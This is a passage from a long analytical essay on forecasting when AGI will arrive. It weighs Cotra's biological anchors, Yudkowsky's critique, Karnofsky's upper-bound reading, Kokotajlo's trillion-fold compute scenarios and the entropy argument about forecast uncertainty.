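Even then, he would treat the forecast as one tool among several. Power doesn't meet these conditions, but he thinks computation comes close enough. He also thinks researchers are more likely to match how efficiently the brain uses computation, which depends on software, than how efficiently it uses energy, which depends on hardware.

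This is the right kind of answer, because it offers evidence that ability increases with computation. The 20-watt example shows that a resource isn't informative merely because brains and computers both consume it, but some resource could still be informative. AI had improved as developers used more computation, and some abilities that programmers had failed for decades to produce had appeared as machines approached the scale of brains.

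The condition about insects is the hardest to check. In the 1988 scene, Yudkowsky tells Moravec that if computing power were what mattered, the supercomputers of the day should have come closer to matching the vision and agility of spiders. Cotra's comparison of the largest networks of 2020 with bees is no easier to test, because nobody has a scale for comparing GPT-3's ability to write a passable essay with a bee's ability to land on a flower. Karnofsky's evidence therefore supports a loose connection between computation and ability, but it doesn't establish whether the conversion factor for AGI is one, a thousand or a millionth.

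### Is the brain an efficient computer?

Yudkowsky is confident that the amount of computation needed to run a mind could eventually fall well below what the brain uses. One reason is that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a task the brain completes in a moment can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some jobs need each step to finish before the next begins. He expects that some tasks requiring an immense amount of parallel work in the brain would take little computation on a machine that could do them in sequence. Precision gives machines a similar advantage, since transistors add numbers exactly and synapses are noisy.

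His other reason is that biology wastes energy. A neuron has to pump thousands of charged atoms back across each stretch of its membrane before it is ready to fire again. He estimates that this makes the brain's computation about half a million times less efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow. If evolution left so much waste in neurons, which are very old, he sees little chance that it perfected the software for general intelligence, which is recent.

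Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, disputed this in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The relevant limit is Landauer's, the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of information. According to interview notes from Open Philanthropy, a brain running on 20 watts could perform at most about 10^22 erasures a second under this limit. Yudkowsky's figure would put the brain at roughly 2 × 10^16. Cannell pointed out that cells copying DNA use about one molecule of fuel per bit, which he considered within a factor of ten of the limit. He also argued that the usual formula gives too low a limit, because it assumes that the computer may take forever or make errors half the time.

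Adele Lopez replied that Cannell had missed the point, because energy efficiency (how little energy each operation takes) is different from computational efficiency (how few operations a task takes). A computer with very energy-efficient transistors can still run a program that wastes operations. Lopez noted that Cannell had himself described neurons as trading speed for energy efficiency. Cannell answered that he was responding to a specific claim by Yudkowsky, who had himself brought up thermodynamics as evidence that the brain is inefficient in general.

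Cannell is right about what Yudkowsky wrote, but Cannell's physics is open to question. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. Nerves that carry a simple signal, such as the command to kick a leg, use far more energy than the information in the signal requires. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a forum post, argues that even very reliable erasure need not take more energy than Landauer's limit. Cannell estimated that an analog system such as the brain needs about 6,000 electronvolts to do the equivalent of multiplying two 8-bit numbers. The post responds that physics doesn't require multiplying that way, and that the minimum for a digital circuit is less than 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 19,000 times lower.

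The two sides were partly discussing different limits. In the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell relied on how small engineers could make components in practice, and set aside very exotic technology. A brain could be nearly as efficient as the best practical machine and still be far less efficient than physics permits.

The three-factor argument holds whichever of them is right, because it requires only that the computation needed for AGI depends on what people know. If the brain were close to optimal in the number of operations it uses, as well as in energy, better knowledge could never let a mind run on much less computation than the brain uses. The brain's figure would then be a lower bound, which would be somewhat useful. But Cannell's evidence was about energy, and even with a lower bound on the computation needed to run a mind, we would not know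 how long people will take to reach it.

### Testing the model on the past

In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character points out that Cotra's model already allows for better algorithms by assuming that the computation required halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that the makers of AGI will use computation in a different way, rather than carry out Cotra's imagined training run with less of it, because researchers look for whichever method reaches their goal with the fewest resources. He also argues that if the halving rate held in the past, older methods should have been able to match newer systems with a modest amount of extra computation.

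A requirement that halves every *h* years falls by a factor of 2^(*n*/*h*) over *n* years. The table below compares the results with the figures Yudkowsky uses.

| Older methods | Newer system to match | Extra computation if *h* = 3 | If *h* = 2.5 | If *h* = 2 | Yudkowsky's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | GPT-2 (2019) | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 2 times | about 2 times |
| 2006 | AlphaGo (2016) | 10 times | 16 times | 32 times | 8 to 16 times |
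| 2006 | The best systems of 2021 | 32 times | 64 times | 181 times | about 50 times |

His numbers are fair readings of the assumption, though at the faster end of the range the last one would be 181. Even so, the result seems absurd. Researchers in 2006 or 2007 could not have built GPT-3 with fifty times as much computation, or with 181 times. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were just beginning to publish a way of training networks with more than a few layers. A year later, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the outputs of 107 separate models because, Yudkowsky explains, there was no standard way to use much more computation in one model and get better answers.

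Yudkowsky put a note in place of Open Philanthropy's reply, saying he couldn't predict what they would say. The commenters suggested several possible replies.

Kokotajlo guessed that Cotra would call the halving time an average, with some tasks improving much faster. The rates do vary a lot. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, another forum post, collects figures that OpenAI published in 2020. After three years of progress, the Transformer, the network design used in GPT-2, matched an earlier design at translating English into French with 61 times less training computation, a halving every six months. AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at Go with eight times less computation after one year, a halving every four months. For the image classifiers in Cotra's main source, each halving took 16 months. An average can hide differences like these, but the translation result suggests that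 a factor of two was far too little for GPT-2.

Cotra herself answered that the test rested on a misreading of her definition. She defines the requirement for a given year as the computation a team about the size of AlphaGo's would need if it had two to five years and could buy as much as it liked at that year's prices. The team can develop new methods during that time. She thought that such a team could have reached the level of the GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo's level several years earlier with significantly more, though she was unsure of the ratios.

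This weakens the test, because a team that started in 2006 with a practically unlimited computer could have experimented until 2011 and perhaps discovered that very large, deep networks work. But it would then have succeeded by acquiring new knowledge, and Yudkowsky says nobody can predict how long that takes. Cotra also claimed only "several years" for AlphaGo, not the full decade in Yudkowsky's version.

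The most useful evidence came from chess experiments, described by Christiano, that compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern engine. A team could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation using modern software, or for far less than a thousandth of the cost using modern hardware. Hardware looks much more important by that measure, but software looks far more important if the target is the standard of play in 2015, because no realistic amount of computation will make the old programs play that well.

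Mark Xu, another commenter, offered a model that explains both results. In his model, every algorithm has a range within which extra computation improves it, and beyond that range the returns diminish steeply. A new algorithm does the old jobs with slightly less computation, but its main benefit is that it can use more computation effectively. The gain is therefore modest when measured on an old job, but may be too large to quantify on a job that only the new algorithm can do.

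Yudkowsky's test gives such a strange result because the halving times come from old jobs, such as matching the image classifier of 2012, while he asks how much computing power the methods of 2006 would need to do the jobs of 2021. The image-classification study doesn't imply that the answer is 50 times what the methods of 2021 need, so he has refuted the idea that a single halving rate works in both directions.

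It is less clear how much this weakens Cotra's forecast. Her forecast also concerns a job that no existing system can do, so it faces the same difficulty. But she starts from 2020, when researchers had a method that kept improving as they gave it more computation, which Yudkowsky says they lacked in 2006. If that method keeps improving all the way to AGI, later discoveries will only reduce the computation required. Lin raised the question of whether it will, and the test can't settle it.

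Kokotajlo thought progress is uneven. Ordinary improvements are probably slower than Cotra's rate, occasional breakthroughs are much faster, and the average is faster than she assumed. A forecaster can include such breakthroughs in the model, and Kokotajlo saw no need to discard it. But he granted that they make the date hard to predict, because it depends so much on when they happen. Karnofsky doubted that a breakthrough big enough to replace deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) was likely by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the advances in AI for nearly a decade, and he suspected the field had changed methods more often before 2012 because it was making less progress.

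### Does the biggest change deserve the most attention?

Carl Shulman, who wrote the top-voted comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, accepted that more research effort and the passage of time have advanced AI, as well as more computation. But the computation used has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI and its supporting software has grown by only a few, so he concluded that forecasters should focus most on computation. He added that new algorithms often don't work well on old hardware, so some of what looks like better knowledge is researchers adapting their methods to bigger machines.

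Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the inference that knowledge plays a small role because research labour has grown slowly. Knowledge accumulates, so even a constant number of researchers can keep producing better algorithms. She asked whether the search methods that chess programs used before AlphaGo could match AlphaGo at Go with any reasonable amount of extra computation, or whether Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Shulman pointed to experiments that pair old software with new hardware and new software with old hardware, in which he said hardware tends to account for more of the improvement. This doesn't fully answer her, because the chess result shows that hardware's share depends on the level of play being measured.

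Another of Shulman's arguments addresses the mad-science example more directly. Suppose we know only that the computation required for AGI lies within the next 15 orders of magnitude, with each equally likely. If developers get through one order of magnitude a year, the chance that AGI becomes possible in the first year is 1 in 15, or about 7%. If they later slow down to one every ten years, the unconditional chance in any given year drops to about 0.7%. So even without knowing the threshold, we can say that developers are much more likely to reach it while spending on computation is growing fast than in a slow period of the same length. For this reason, Shulman advised putting extra probability on the coming decade or so.

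The same reasoning applies to Moore's Law of Mad Science. If the minimum IQ were equally likely to be anywhere from 190 to 290, and the cleverest people had an IQ of 190, there would be a 1% chance of catastrophe every 18 months. That doesn't give a date, but it does give some information. Yudkowsky's example gives none only because nothing in it limits where the threshold might be. Shulman's reply is good if something does limit the requirement for AGI. He thought evolution helped to do so, and this use of biology needs a separate defence.

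Cannell mostly agreed with Shulman but thought Yudkowsky was partly right. Conventional chips were approaching physical limits, so hardware was becoming easier to predict than algorithms. Important new algorithms tend to change how fast performance improves with scale, and he thought nearly all the remaining uncertainty lay there.

### What Yudkowsky offers in place of a date

Yudkowsky advises throwing the calculation away, so that it doesn't influence anyone's thinking, and not expecting good information about timing until AGI is close. He says people who aren't at the leading edge of the field should plan on no more than two years' warning, and perhaps less if they aren't watching carefully. Two years before the first aeroplane and the first nuclear weapon, he says, people were still predicting that they were 50 years away. Others had announced them as imminent decades too early.

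Yudkowsky allows that someone could do better, and he recommends searching for a model that makes narrower predictions. He says anyone who fails to find one should express their ignorance as rough probabilities and not mistake these for facts about the world. A researcher might know something the rest of the field doesn't, and so have a real idea of the date, but Yudkowsky would expect that person to also make bold, correct predictions about the nearer future.

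The Open Philanthropy character objects that this is unfair, because giving a wide distribution takes no great foresight. The character argues that Yudkowsky must have a median of his own, and asks why he doesn't have to predict next year's events too. Yudkowsky admits that he must have some implicit distribution, but says he has never tried to put a year on its median because he fears that a stated number would be worse than his intuitions. He acknowledges that he acts like someone whose median is well before 2050. Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

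The character's complaint is reasonable. A forecaster who spreads the arrival of AGI over eighty years has not claimed to know much, and it seems odd to ask more of her than of someone who keeps his own distribution private. Cotra also made checkable predictions about the near future, such as a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. But correct predictions about spending and chip prices would support only her estimate of how much computation is available, and would help little in judging how much AGI needs. Yudkowsky's test is more useful when the near-term predictions are about what AI systems will be able to do.

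Christiano asked what the alternative was. He thought that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should compare it with another method, and that forecasts like Moravec's had done fairly well against the competition. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, answered that good forecasters often can't explain everything they do, and that their criticism of a method can be valuable even if they don't have a full replacement. Christiano agreed, but maintained that "the trick that never works", a phrase from the dialogue's title, is an overstatement without evidence about how often the trick has worked. His objection to the title is fair, but it has less force against the three-factor argument, which would apply even if some earlier forecast had happened to be right.

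Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought that people want a clean procedure that sounds objective, but would do better to learn many facts about the subject and enough about their own minds to know when to trust them, and to keep learning and refining their model. He saw no reason why a neater method must exist.

Yudkowsky argues that neither biology nor any general rule of forecasting can replace knowledge of how AGI will work. His argument therefore also applies to forecasts that ignore the brain and extrapolate the price of chips or the growth of AI companies' budgets, because the forecaster still has to say how much computing or money AGI will take. He also thinks that people with a lot of relevant knowledge usually fail to predict when inventions will arrive, so he doesn't promise that learning enough about AI will let anyone name the year.

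Adam Shimi, who wrote several long comments interpreting the dialogue, thinks useful facts come so late because a forecaster can't turn an amount of computation into a date without knowing how computation becomes AGI. In his view, anyone who knows that more or less knows how to build AGI, so by then it is very near. This may be too strong. Researchers could find that a method keeps getting better with scale, and measure how quickly, some years before anyone can afford to scale it up to AGI. They would then know something about how much computation AGI requires without knowing how to build it with less, though they would still have to assume that the improvement continues beyond the scales they measured.

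## Can a biological figure set limits on the date even if it cannot give one?

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method and explained why he relied on it anyway. Cotra's calculation leaves out known influences that will almost certainly matter, whereas a climate model combines estimates of every major influence on temperature into a best guess. Her calculation treats transformative AI as the product of one enormous run of trial and error on the hardest tasks, but Karnofsky doubted that anyone would build it that way. He expected narrow systems to prove useful first and bring in money and data, until some combination of broader systems could automate research. A breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could make the date much earlier, while trouble finding the right training data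 could make it much later.

He used the calculation to set a limit. If developers can afford even the brute-force route by some year, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one by then. That year is a soft upper bound on the date of AGI, which could still arrive later. On this reading, the calculation still works as a limit even if the makers of AGI use some other method, as Yudkowsky insists they will.

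Karnofsky gave his own probabilities for transformative AI, along with the range outside which he would struggle to understand someone's reasoning.

| Arrival by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

Under Cotra's projections, a developer could afford by 2060 to train a network ten times the size of a human brain, even on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt once. Researchers would also have had forty years to solve other problems. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He usually uses that phrase for a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered this estimate to 50% because he thought the burden of proof lay with those predicting something so drastic.

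These limits are wide, but they exclude the common view that transformative AI is far off and can safely be ignored, which was the view Karnofsky most wanted to change. An upper bound can't show that an early date is wrong, and Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that Bio Anchors gives somebody who expects AGI soon on other grounds no reason to change their mind.

### Did Cotra mean it as a bound?

Yudkowsky's Open Philanthropy character says a key assumption is that developers will train AGI by gradient descent. Karnofsky objected that the real report doesn't depend on this. Cotra wrote that once one route is affordable, it is plausible that "somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route", and she applied this even to methods unrelated to modern machine learning. Since she estimated the cost of only one of many routes, her probabilities should be too low if she was right about that route.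 Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were too low.

But Cotra treated her median as a rough central estimate rather than an upper bound, because other simplifications, such as ignoring every obstacle except computation, made the date earlier. She admitted that she was weighing many considerations in her head. So Yudkowsky was disputing a position she actually held when he denied that errors in either direction were equally likely. Karnofsky's interpretation is consistent with her reasoning about routes that need less computation, but it draws a weaker conclusion from the calculation than she did.

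### What the bound needs

The limit fails if the brute-force approach doesn't work however much computation developers use. It also fails if Cotra badly underestimated the cost, or if nobody is willing to pay for the approach once it becomes affordable.

Her alternative forecasts vary widely with the cost and spending assumptions. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her median is 2040 with aggressive inputs, 2050 with her best guesses and 2090 with conservative inputs. This range sets only a loose limit on the date, although even the conservative inputs give a 60% chance by 2100. The chance by 2036 is 45% with the aggressive inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 2% with the conservative inputs.

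The commenter greghb, who had worked on tests for language systems, thought Cotra had paid too little attention to the data the network would learn from. In greghb's view, GPT-3's developers were lucky because people had already written huge amounts of text, and a network can learn a lot by predicting the next word. But nobody knew whether that text contained enough to teach a network physics, for example, and nobody had a good way to check whether a network had learned any.

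Kokotajlo replied that money can usually buy data. A company spending $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend a tenth as much on 2,000 professionals, paying them $100,000 a year for five years to produce training material. greghb answered that buying data seems to work because people have mostly tackled tasks for which the data is easy to produce. Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most specifics and thought his objection was stronger than the ones Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He kept his estimates because he expected companies to work on data once computation was plentiful, and several decades is a long time to do so. He also suggested that AIs could learn by competing with one another, since he thought other humans were most of what made the human environment challenging.

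### Irrelevant, or predictably too late?

Yudkowsky denies that the route works. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the Open Philanthropy character asks whether its calculation doesn't at least provide a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the architecture can produce human intelligence, which he considers "not only tentative but probably false". He mostly suspected that the exact design of GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the techniques of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. (Alexander's later verdict in Astral Codex Ten is that Cotra was right about scaling.)

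Karnofsky didn't think the exact design would work either. But he thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, especially with decades to invent improvements and better training environments, and he called this modified claim "tentative and probably true". He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had spent little of the dialogue on it. This is a fair complaint, because Yudkowsky spent much more of the dialogue arguing that researchers will find methods that need less compute, which a defender of the bound can accept.

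The Open Philanthropy character also asks Yudkowsky to choose between two criticisms. Yudkowsky says the estimate is predictably too high because somebody will find a method that needs less compute, perhaps a mature version of "mixture-of-experts", in which engineers train smaller networks in pieces and combine them. The character replies that he can say this only if the original method would work with roughly the estimated amount of compute, which would make the estimate a soft upper bound. If that method might not work, or might need far more compute, then AGI could just as well arrive later than the forecast.

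Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and now says that the biological estimate, on its own terms, tells us very little about when AGI will arrive. He separately thinks, from his own model of the world, that Open Philanthropy's dates are too late. These claims are consistent, since he can reject the estimate and still have independent reasons to expect AGI sooner. But the second claim now rests on a model that he never sets out in enough detail for anyone else to check. He can't support it by saying that people will find methods that need less compute unless he also grants that the compute-heavy method sets an upper limit on the date.

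The character has already asked whether this reasoning should have led Yudkowsky to tell Moravec in 1988 to expect AGI before 2010, since engineers were bound to improve on biology. Yudkowsky gives this some weight. He did talk that way when he was young, and once wore a T-shirt spray-painted "Singularity 2005". He now thinks the right answer then was "I don't know".

Yudkowsky suggests that readers who insist on using biology take two bad anchors instead of one. The high anchor is the computation evolution used to produce brains, and the low one is the computation needed to run a single brain. As knowledge improves, the computation needed to build AGI moves from the first towards the second, and he expects this to continue. He calls this a clever argument for helping people make mostly the same mistakes but get a slightly better answer, and he warns against using the movement to predict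 a date. As a ceiling, the high anchor still assumes that rerunning evolution on a large enough computer would work. His doubts about GPT-3's design don't apply to this ceiling, but it may be too high to be useful.

### Two searches through the same space

Karnofsky did not see how the total computation used by evolution could be irrelevant. He agreed that 10^43 operations was a poor median, but thought it could serve as an upper bound because people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had. He suspected the anonymous forecaster of 2006 may also have meant it as one.

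Shimi replied that Karnofsky was assuming what Yudkowsky disputed. Shimi pictured evolution and human research as two paths through the space of possible designs. Evolution changes organisms blindly, while researchers have insights and build on them. If the paths are very different and may not even lead to the same part of the space, we can infer little about the resources one requires from the resources the other requires. Anyone who uses evolution to predict research has to show that the two are related closely enough.

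Cannell thought the burden of proof lay on the other side, because researchers know about the brain and some of deep learning came from studying it. If they copied the brain completely, they would reach the same design as evolution, whichever path they took. Shimi answered that reverse-engineering a brain takes a great deal of human insight and is still nothing like evolution. Cannell's point supports Moravec's kind of estimate more than the evolution count, because people who copy a finished design learn how much computation it takes to run and don't have to repeat the search that produced it.

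Karnofsky answered that a large difference between two processes does not refute the guess that the second will need no more computation than the first. He is right that an upper bound requires less than Shimi demanded. Shimi granted that simulating evolution in enough detail would provide an upper bound, but he thought the total was too large to matter for timelines. Nobody knows how much detail is enough. Karnofsky pointed out that even the evolution anchor implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

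But that probability depends on more than the price of computers. In the calculation that gave 2078 for the evolution anchor, the largest training run uses only about 10^36 FLOP. The other five orders of magnitude come from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms will cut the requirement by a factor of 100,000. So evolution's total may limit the computation needed, but turning that into a limit on the date requires a forecast of how quickly knowledge will improve, which Yudkowsky says nobody can make.

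### Would a $1,000 rerun of evolution change anyone's mind?

In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, a sceptical reader asked what important claim anyone could base on 10^43 operations. Another reader imagined someone who has no idea whether AI is one year away or a thousand, and who then learns that in a particular year $1,000 and a few hours will buy as much computation as all of evolution. The reader argued that this person should now think it less likely that AI will arrive centuries after that year.

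The sceptic replied that nobody had told us that. The defender looked up the figures and found that 10^43 operations would take about a year on a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer powered by a star's entire output. Few people reading a report on AI timelines wonder whether AGI will come before or after such a computer, so this limit is of little use to them.

An upper limit on the size of experiment needed for AGI can matter even if nobody ever comes close to running one that large. One participant imagined that every government bans AI experiments more than ten times the size of the largest so far, and that somebody then proves a hundred times that size would be enough for AGI. The ban would prevent the larger experiment, but the proof should still make AGI seem closer, because if a hundred times is enough today, ten times may be enough after another decade of research.

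A further comment gave figures for this, spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude as Shulman had. Each order has a 2.5% chance if the ceiling is 40 orders above what developers can do now, and 5% if it is 20. The table below assumes a 90% chance that 20 more orders will be enough, rather than a fixed ceiling, and compares three ways of distributing that 90% across the 20 orders.

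| What the forecaster believes | Chance that 6 more orders are enough | Chance that 20 are enough | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling at 20; even chances up to 40 | 15% | 50% | 20 orders |
| Ceiling; even chances below it | 27% | 90% | 11 orders |
| Ceiling; cheap methods likely, with 60% on the first 6 orders | 60% | 90% | 5 orders |
| Ceiling; only costly methods likely, with 80% on orders 15 to 20 | 4% | 90% | 17 orders |

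If developers gain one order of magnitude every three years, the last three medians are 33, 15 and 51 years away. The ceiling rules out a median above 20 orders, but the forecaster needs another reason to choose among lower medians.

The sceptic objected to spreading the chances evenly. Programmers often find ways to cut an algorithm's compute tenfold, the sceptic argued, but reductions of many orders of magnitude usually come from switching to a different kind of algorithm, and the compute needed for the old kind is then almost no guide to the compute needed for the new one. Neural networks could stop improving short of AGI however much compute a rerun of evolution would take. The defender replied that in ordinary computing problems, such as those involving networks of points and links, the running time of a slow method is often a useful guide to that of a very different one. The defender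 thought the same was true of machine learning but had much less evidence there, and offered the even spread only as a first guess for someone who knew nothing else.

### What could anyone build with a trillion times more computation?

Kokotajlo, in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), proposed a ceiling that people could judge from what they knew of AI. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude.) He imagined that in 2016 a fairy made every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind could then have spent 10^35 FLOP on a system like AlphaStar instead of 10^23. He described five projects that researchers could have tried by the end of 2020:

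- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain. It learns to play the 30,000 games in an online store, reads the internet and talks with billions of people.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model trained on the world's text, audio and video. The developers organise calls to the model like a bureaucracy, which divides large tasks into small ones. They run 50,000 such bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, keep the ones that perform best and repeat.
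- Crystal Nights is a simulated world in which creatures evolve. Cotra's total for evolution was 10^41 FLOP, so the developers have to be a million times more efficient than nature. They start with large-brained animals and give food to those that solve puzzles.
- Skunkworks designs machines by simulating thousands of variations and improving the best ones, much as engineers had already designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft.
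- Neuromorph simulates a scanned human brain, filling in missing details at random. It runs 100,000 versions for a simulated year each, selects among them and repeats this 100,000 times.

Kokotajlo then asked how likely it was that at least one such project would have produced transformative AI. This amounts to asking how likely it is that *R*, the training requirement with 2020 methods, is 10^35 FLOP or less. Cotra's distribution gives about 50%. Kokotajlo said 90%, and would have said 99% if he had ignored other people's disagreement and the possibility that he had missed something.

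Someone who answers 80% should have an earlier median than Cotra's, other things being equal. Suppose they move 30 percentage points of her probability from above 10^35 to below it, raising the total below from 50% to 80%. If they spread the increase in proportion to her existing probabilities, each probability below 10^35 is multiplied by 1.6. Her model's 30% chance of enough computation by slightly after 2040 then becomes 48%, so the median moves from about 2050 to about 2040.

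This version of the bound needs only one of the five designs to work, but they could all fail together. Kokotajlo later gave about a 20% chance that language models would stop improving predictably with scale within six orders of magnitude, in which case Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail, and perhaps OmegaStar too. He had also largely left readers to judge whether the projects would be transformative. One reviewer complained that figures such as 50,000 generations sound impressive, but nobody knows how they relate to results. Kokotajlo answered that his real argument was to extrapolate the measured improvement of existing systems to that scale.

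Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, questioned Neuromorph by considering a worm with only 302 neurons. Simulating 100 worms for a day each, over 100 generations, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost around $3. Shah asked why nobody had done this for worms if the method works so well for people. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because a worm's genome can specify each of its few neurons individually, while a human's has to rely on general rules. Shah answered that even if this made the job a hundred times harder, it would cost only $300. Kokotajlo conceded that he hadn't studied the research on worms. He had already rated Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed, though still above 50%.

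Even a reader who accepts all five projects might wonder why they should affect forecasts for the next decade, when nobody will have anything like a trillion times more computation. In the discussion under *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a reviewer compared the argument to showing that someone could make a product with 10^12 dollars, and asked why that would make 10^6 dollars any more likely to be enough. Kokotajlo replied that if you think a bridge might need anywhere from 100 to a billion tons of steel, and then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, you should raise the probability of all the smaller amounts, including the smallest.

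Another participant used two coin tosses to show that this isn't always right. You score 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second toss is heads, a score of 3 is impossible. Raising the other two in proportion would give 67% and 33%, but the correct chances are 50% each, because the tosses are independent. Similarly, someone might give a 20% chance that a particular low-compute approach to AI will work within five orders of magnitude. Learning that a different approach, which needs much more compute, would succeed at twelve needn't change that 20%.

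Kokotajlo accepted the logic but doubted that the low-compute and high-compute cases were so separate. If current methods would work with twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, they might also work with nine or six. Someone who thinks twelve would probably be enough, but gives six very little chance, has to believe that the requirement falls in a narrow range just below twelve, and he saw no evidence precise enough to justify that. The other participant agreed that the probability for the first six orders should rise somewhat, though by less than simple rescaling would imply.

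## If you might be wrong, should you move towards someone else's date?

Late in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Humbali argues that the mere possibility of being wrong should move Yudkowsky from his earlier median towards Open Philanthropy's forecast. Humbali offers some mathematics in support, but this case against short timelines doesn't depend on any fact about brains or computers.

Someone who expects AGI soon has to fit most of their probability into a few years, so each of those years gets a large share. A later forecast spreads the probability more thinly. Entropy measures this spread. For a forecast that gives year *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is

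*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A forecast that makes AGI equally likely in each of the next 16 years, and impossible after that, has an entropy of 4 bits and a median of 8 years. Spreading the same probability evenly over 64 years raises the entropy to 6 bits and moves the median to 32 years. Humbali concludes that anyone who doubts their own forecast should raise its entropy, and that doing so will move the median later.

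### A median 50,000 years away

Yudkowsky replies with a forecaster who knows only that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and who guesses that it will take about as long again. By Humbali's measure this person is extremely unsure. But suppose that the chance of AGI is the same every year. With a median of *M* years, the probability of no AGI in the first *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*M*), and for the next thousand years that is

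2^(−1,000/50,000) ≈ 98.6%

This forecast has about 17.6 bits of entropy, compared with 6.9 bits for a constant yearly chance of AGI with a 30-year median. But someone who holds it should be willing to bet at about 70 to 1 that nobody builds AGI this millennium, and Humbali admits that he would call such a person overconfident.

The exact shape of the forecast makes little difference. Under another common rule for cases like this, something that has lasted *t* years has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *x*) of lasting *x* more, so the chance of another 1,000 years without AGI is 98.0%.

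Humbali then changes his standard and says that a median of 30 years is about as uncertain as anybody could be, because a later median implies that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years and an earlier one implies that it probably will. But every forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive before its own median. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, someone whose median is 10 years gives 87.5% to AGI within 30 years, which sounds overconfident to Humbali. His own median of 30 years implies a 79% chance of no AGI within 10 years, which should sound just as overconfident to the other person. Humbali chose 30 years as the period to be unsure about, and he has no mathematical reason for that choice.

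### Maximum entropy needs an assumption

Humbali also says that doubt should move a forecast "in the direction of maximum entropy". Entropy has no maximum for an event that could happen in any future year, because probability spread evenly over *N* years has an entropy of log₂ *N*, and a forecaster can always make *N* larger.

Maximizing entropy does produce an answer if the average waiting time is fixed. Among all forecasts with an average wait of *m* years, the one with the most entropy gives AGI a constant chance of 1/*m* each year, and its median is about 0.69*m*. An average wait of 43 years gives a median of 30, and an average of 72,000 years gives a median of 50,000. Both of the forecasts above therefore have maximum entropy for an assumed average. The date comes from that assumption, and maximizing entropy determines only the shape of the distribution.

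David A. Dalrymple, who wrote a longer analysis of Humbali's mistake, starts from the point that entropy depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For separate years, his general formula becomes

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ (*p*ᵢ / μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the weight that the forecaster attaches to year *i* before considering any evidence. Humbali silently gives every year the same weight. Someone who gave equal weight to each order of magnitude would get a very different result. Suppose that both of them are sure AGI will take between 1 and 1,000 years. Equal years put the median at about 500 years and give a 1% chance of AGI within 10. Equal orders of magnitude put the median at about 32 years and the chance within 10 at one in three. Each of these is the maximum-entropy forecast for its own choice of weights.

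Equal weights are easy to justify for a shuffled pack of cards, because swapping any two cards leaves us knowing as much as before. Dalrymple points out that years aren't like this. Reversing the order of all future years would change our situation, since next year resembles this one far more than the year 9000 does. He thinks Humbali makes a second mistake when responding to Yudkowsky's 50,000-year example. Humbali measures everybody's confidence by how far their forecasts are from his own, and presents this as a neutral starting point.

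Even if we accept equal weights for years, more entropy needn't mean a later date. A commenter on the dialogue noted that one can move probability from the peak around 2050 to earlier years. For example, suppose a forecast gives the five decades from 2021 to 2070 probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, spread evenly within each decade, so that its median is 2045. Moving 15 percentage points from the 2040s to the 2020s and 5 to the 2030s raises the entropy from 5.4 bits to 5.6 and lowers the median to 2040.

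### What a 20% doubt does to a forecast

A better way to allow for error is to say how likely it is that one's model is wrong, and what one would believe in that case. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster has a model with a constant yearly chance of AGI and a median of 2035. She gives her model 80% and some alternative the other 20%. The combined median is the year *t* in which

0.8 × *F*(*t*) + 0.2 × *G*(*t*) = 50%

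*F* and *G* are the probabilities of AGI by that year under her model and the alternative. For Cotra's forecast, the table below uses a straight line between her 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052.

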